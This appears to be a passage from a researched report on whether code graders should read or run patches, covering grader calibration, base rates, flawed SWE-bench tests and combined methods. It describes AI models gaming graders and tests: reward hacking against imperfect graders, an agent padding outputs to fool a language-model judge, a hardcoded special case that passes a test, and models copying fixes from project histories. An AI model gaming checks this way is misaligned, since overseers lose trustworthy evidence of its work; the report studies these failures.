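The model trained with Dockerless scored within 1.3 points of the one trained with real tests on all three benchmarks. But real tests improved the model by only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the rewards had little room to differ. On Verified, the gap between Dockerless and real tests was two problems out of 500. The model trained with real tests also had fully installed environments to work in, and the others did not, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

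The main saving is in setup rather than training time. An agent took about 38 minutes on average to attempt a problem, and Dockerless took about three more minutes to grade the attempt. Zeng and colleagues also needed real test results for 3,700 problems to train Dockerless.

Training without installed environments seems to hurt performance more in some languages than in others. In an earlier training stage, in which the model learned from selected examples, the version trained without environments had a solve rate 7 percentage points lower in Rust and 13 points lower in C than the version trained with them. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the lack of compiler error messages explains the gap, but they caution that two languages don't prove this.

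*SWE-RM* reports that adding the grader's score to real test results raised the coding model's result on SWE-bench Verified from 51.8% with tests alone to 54.8%. With the grader's score alone, the model improved faster at first but levelled off lower than with both. On four other benchmarks, results with the grader's score alone were within about a point of those with tests alone.

A grader that is good at picking the best attempt can still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* compared two early graders that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with the first went smoothly, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The second grader's AUC was 9.5 points lower, and its scores were much less well calibrated. When a grader is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. Selection depends only on which attempt scores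 highest, but reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score, so inflated scores for bad patches teach the model to write more of them.

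## When must a grader run the code, and what does running it leave unsettled?

A grader should run the code when its verdict depends on exact values from a long chain of dependent steps, a large memory, heavy arithmetic or a library whose source it doesn't have. It should also run the code when the code's author benefits if incorrect code passes. Reading can be enough when the run is short, when the grader has a shortcut, or when its scores only decide which candidates to run later.

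### Reasons for the rule

Nobody knows a shortcut for computing the function `f` with a 300-digit modulus m, so a grader that only reads the code has to do every multiplication itself, and one wrong digit can make every later result wrong. The grader needs to do this only if the verdict depends on the exact value. If a test checks only that `f` returns a number below m, the remainder operation in the loop guarantees that for a list of any length.

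A grader that only reads the code may have to guess what a library function does from its name, as the grader that Ugare and Chandra tested sometimes did. Running the code avoids this guess because it uses the actual library code.

A grader that reads code without running it can misjudge it even when the run would be short. The Django patch that called the wrong `format` function failed within a few steps, but a grader misjudged it because it hadn't looked up the function. Reading is most reliable when the grader has found the definition of every function the run calls.

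As with simulated runs, a grader can make more errors and still be useful when it chooses among candidates than when it gives a final verdict. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a grader that predicts a test report for each patch without running it. Using this grader to choose the best of eight attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. With two other trained graders, the share rose to 59.4% and 59.6%.

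Zeng and colleagues also used their reading grader's rankings to pick 4,000 of 16,000 recorded attempts as training examples. A model trained on those solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for a random 4,000 and 60.0% for 4,000 attempts collected in fully installed environments.

*SWE-RM* reports that graders trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make worse choices as the number of candidates grew, because each added candidate is another chance for a bad attempt to get an inflated score and be chosen over a good one.

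Zeng and colleagues point out that many private and older codebases have no reproducible environment or no adequate tests. A grader may then only be able to read the code, and a pass based on reading is weaker evidence than one based on a run. Simulated runs are a poor substitute because they are least accurate on long or arithmetic-heavy programs. A proof of execution requires someone else to have run the code.

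### What reading saves

A processor carries out about a billion simple steps per second, while a language model writes tens to hundreds of tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second and one token per step, a model would need 116 days to trace one second of the processor's work. Python programs run more slowly, at tens of millions of simple operations per second, but a model tracing one would still be more than 100,000 times slower than running it.

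The time that reading saves is therefore mostly setup time. Suppose building an environment takes ten minutes and running the tests takes one second, while a grader that only reads the code writes 20,000 tokens in 200 seconds. For a single patch, reading is three times as fast. But 16 patches to the same version of a repository can share one environment, so running the tests on all of them takes just over ten minutes, including setup. Reading them one after another takes 53 minutes.

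In measurements from training, Zeng and colleagues' grader took longer per patch than running the tests in environments that already existed. Its advantage is that it doesn't need those environments, which even advanced automated systems can create for only a limited share of repositories.

### How many of the passed patches are good

How far to trust a pass depends on both the grader's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all patches that are good.

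In Ugare and Chandra's experiment with difficult pairs, the better of their two methods correctly classified 93.0% of equivalent pairs and 82.9% of non-equivalent ones. (The 93.0% in their second experiment is overall accuracy.) If a grader with these rates compared each new patch with a known correct one, it would pass 93.0% of good patches and 17.1% of bad ones.

If 200 of 1,000 patches are good, the grader passes 186 of them. It also passes 137 of the 800 bad patches. Only 186 of the 323 patches it passes are good, or 58%. Other base rates give very different results:

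| Good patches before grading | Good among those passed | Good among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | under 1% |
| 20% | 58% | 2% |
| 50% | 84% | 8% |
| 80% | 96% | 25% |

These figures are illustrative. The error rates come from a deliberately hard test set, and the same grader might make fewer mistakes on ordinary patches. But it could also use one patch in each pair as a reference, which graders often can't do. When He and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 as a plain agent without reference patches, it accepted 60 of 64 good patches and 35 of 64 bad ones. If 20% of patches were good, only 30% of those it accepted would be good.

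At that base rate, a grader that passes 93% of good patches must pass no more than about 1.2% of bad ones for 95% of its passes to be right. Cutting the share of bad patches it passes from 17.1% to 1.2% would raise overall accuracy only from 85% to 98%, which understates the improvement.

### Training against a grader that makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the patches don't depend on the grader. In reinforcement learning they do, because training makes a model produce more of whatever the grader passes, including bad patches.

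Consider a simplified form of training. Each round keeps only the patches that the grader passed, and the next model produces the same kinds of patches in the same proportions. The first model's patches are 20% good, and the grader starts with the same error rates as before. The result depends on how its mistakes are distributed:

| Rounds of training | Good patches, if mistakes are spread evenly | Good patches, if mistakes all involve one kind | Patches passed, if mistakes all involve one kind |
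|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 96% |
| 2 | 88% | 56% | 96% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 26% | 98% |

If every bad patch has the same 17.1% chance of passing each time, training works well, because bad patches keep dropping out. But a grader's mistakes usually have causes, such as a misleading comment or function name. Suppose instead that 17.1% of the bad patches are of a kind that always passes, and the rest never pass. The first round removes the obvious failures. After that, the deceptive patches pass more often than good ones, so they gradually replace them. A developer who looked only at the grader's verdicts would see a 98% pass rate and might think the model was still improving.

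*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments on reinforcement learning with a fixed, imperfect grader. The language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed this.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines tasks that a grader marks against a list of criteria, including medical tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the score from a stronger panel of graders improved much less and then levelled off. On the medical tasks, when the training grader judged that the model being trained had newly met a criterion, the stronger panel disagreed about 39% of the time early in training and about 64% of the time by the end. The pattern was the same for three sizes of model.

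During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to get wrong answers past a language-model judge by adding complicated text to its outputs. After noticing this, the developers stopped it by adding a check on the style of the outputs.

Not all grader errors have this effect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models against several deliberately weakened graders, while an exact checker scored every answer. Errors did no harm if they left the ranking of answers intact, including errors by a language-model judge. This fits the table above, where the share of good patches begins to fall only when one kind of bad patch does better than the good ones. The models explained the decisions of rules written as code, so the result may not carry over to patches for large repositories.

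For patches, the evidence is mixed. Zeng and colleagues' model did nearly as well when trained with a grader that read patches without running them as with real tests, but that grader compared each patch with a reference solution, which probably made it harder to fool. In *SWE-RM*, a model trained only on a poorly calibrated grader's scores solved between half and two thirds as many problems on four benchmarks as one trained on real tests.

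A developer can keep using a grader that only reads code to set the reward, and run the tests on a random sample of the patches it accepts. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share that pass to within about five percentage points, and repeating this during training would show whether that share was falling.

### Tests that are wrong or check too little

Running code against a test shows whether the code passes, but the test itself may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

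In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests checked for details that the description didn't require. One problem is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

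The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. Flawed problems are likely to be over-represented among them. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that only about 5% to 10% of the problems are invalid.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. One review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 27.4% broken, and another by software engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

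Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Epoch AI warns that a patch can also pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified while adding bugs they don't cover. The model with the best reported result on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks are broken, then at least 8% to 14% of all tasks are broken ones that the model passed.

These flaws also affect the accuracy figures for reading graders, because researchers treated test results as the right answers. A grader is marked wrong if it accepts a good patch that an overly strict test rejected, or if it spots a real bug that the tests missed. Some of the measured errors may therefore be errors in the tests, though nobody has published how many.

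An author who wants a pass can also write code for the test instead of the task. Take the earlier request for the second-largest distinct number in a list, where the only test expects 3 for [5, 5, 3]:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [5, 5, 3]:
        return 3
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

This passes, but it returns 7 for [7, 7, 4] when the answer should be 4. A reader would notice the special case at once.

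Models can also get past tests in less obvious ways, such as copying or remembering existing code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

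### Runs that are unreliable, slow or unsafe

The same code can pass on one machine and fail on another. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of that benchmark's 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some need network access, and others specify incompatible versions of the software they depend on. OpenAI used 477 of the problems to test GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

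Small amounts of unreliability add up over a large test suite. If each of 100 tests has an independent 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the patch, a good patch passes them all only 37% of the time. Rerunning the failed tests usually reveals this kind of fault, but not a missing dependency, which makes a test fail every time.

Some runs also take too long to repeat for every candidate. Maimon and colleagues give nine hours as the maximum for a run on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. At that length, grading 16 attempts would take 144 hours of machine time. Reading the code first may be enough to reject some attempts, such as a program that never saves its results.

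Isolation protects against untested code that deletes files or sends data elsewhere, but it can change the result. A test that needs the network will fail if the grader has blocked access to it. Recorded server replies can solve this problem if the patched code makes the same requests as before.

### Graders that both read and run

Reading patches first can reduce the number of runs. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 patches, a grader could read them all and run only the 323 it judged correct. This would avoid about two thirds of the runs but lose 14 of the 200 good patches. Reliable tests would then reject the 137 bad patches among the 323. Reading first saves a lot if each run takes a lot of time or compute, but little if most of that goes into building one environment that all the patches share.

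*R2E-Gym* (2025) compares grading code by reading it, by running it, and by combining the two. A 32-billion-parameter model made 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem and solved 64.4% of the problems at least once. The graders had to choose one attempt for each problem without seeing the official tests. One grader read each patch with the log of the agent's work. The other ran the project's existing tests and new ones written by a trained model.

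| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Running only | 43.7% |
| Reading only | 42.8% |
| Reading, then running existing tests | 47.4% |
| Reading, then running existing and new tests | 51.0% |

The combined method keeps the patches with the highest reading scores, then discards those that do worse on the existing tests. Among the rest, it chooses the patch that passes the most new tests. The reading score lies between 0 and 1, so it breaks ties but can't outweigh one more passed test.

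Reading and running had different weaknesses. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones, so many patches tied. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The reading grader could separate patches that tied on tests, but it relied heavily on the agent's own comments. In one case, it passed an incorrect patch after giving the most weight to passages where the agent said the fix worked. But the agent's log also contained useful evidence, because showing the grader only the patch lowered the share of problems solved from 42.8% to 37.6%.

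Better tests helped more than extra attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 21 raised the combined method's score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of writing tests raised it to 49.3%. All these figures come from old models, and stronger ones might write better tests and read code more accurately.

Reading code can sometimes work better than running it. *SWE-RM* compared its reading grader with two that ran model-written tests, with each grader choosing among 32 attempts per problem from a larger Qwen coding model. The reading grader's choices solved 74.6% of the problems, and the other two graders' choices solved 65.0% and 67.6%. This shows that running poor tests can be less useful than reading carefully, but not that reading is better in general, because the reading grader was trained on much more data than earlier ones.

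For training, *SWE-RM* combined test results and the reading score in one reward. A patch that passes the tests gets 1 plus its reading score. A finished patch that fails gets only its reading score, and an unfinished attempt gets its reading score minus 0.5. A failing patch therefore can't get a higher reward than a passing one, however high its reading score. The reading score still lets the model learn from problems where every attempt fails, because some failures are closer to a solution than others.

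This reward gave the three-point gain over tests alone on SWE-bench Verified, and gains of between 1.5 and 2.5 points on the four other benchmarks. The combination doesn't correct a faulty test, though, since a bad patch that passes still gets at least 1.

A model can also write new tests, but it may get the expected outputs wrong. Lee and Huang report that CodeSIM's performance fell by 9.3 points when its developers added such tests, keeping only those that the model produced twice. Lee and Huang's property checks don't need exact outputs. For example, a program that rotates a list must return the same items it received. This check would miss some errors, such as returning the list unchanged, but it is less likely to reject a correct program.

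Cases where reading the code and running it lead to different verdicts are good candidates for human review. If a patch looks correct but fails, the test may be too strict, as with `get_annotation`. If a patch looks wrong but passes, the tests may have missed something, as with the special case for [5, 5, 3].

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro used a similar combination to check the tests themselves. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the tests then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They named insufficient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.
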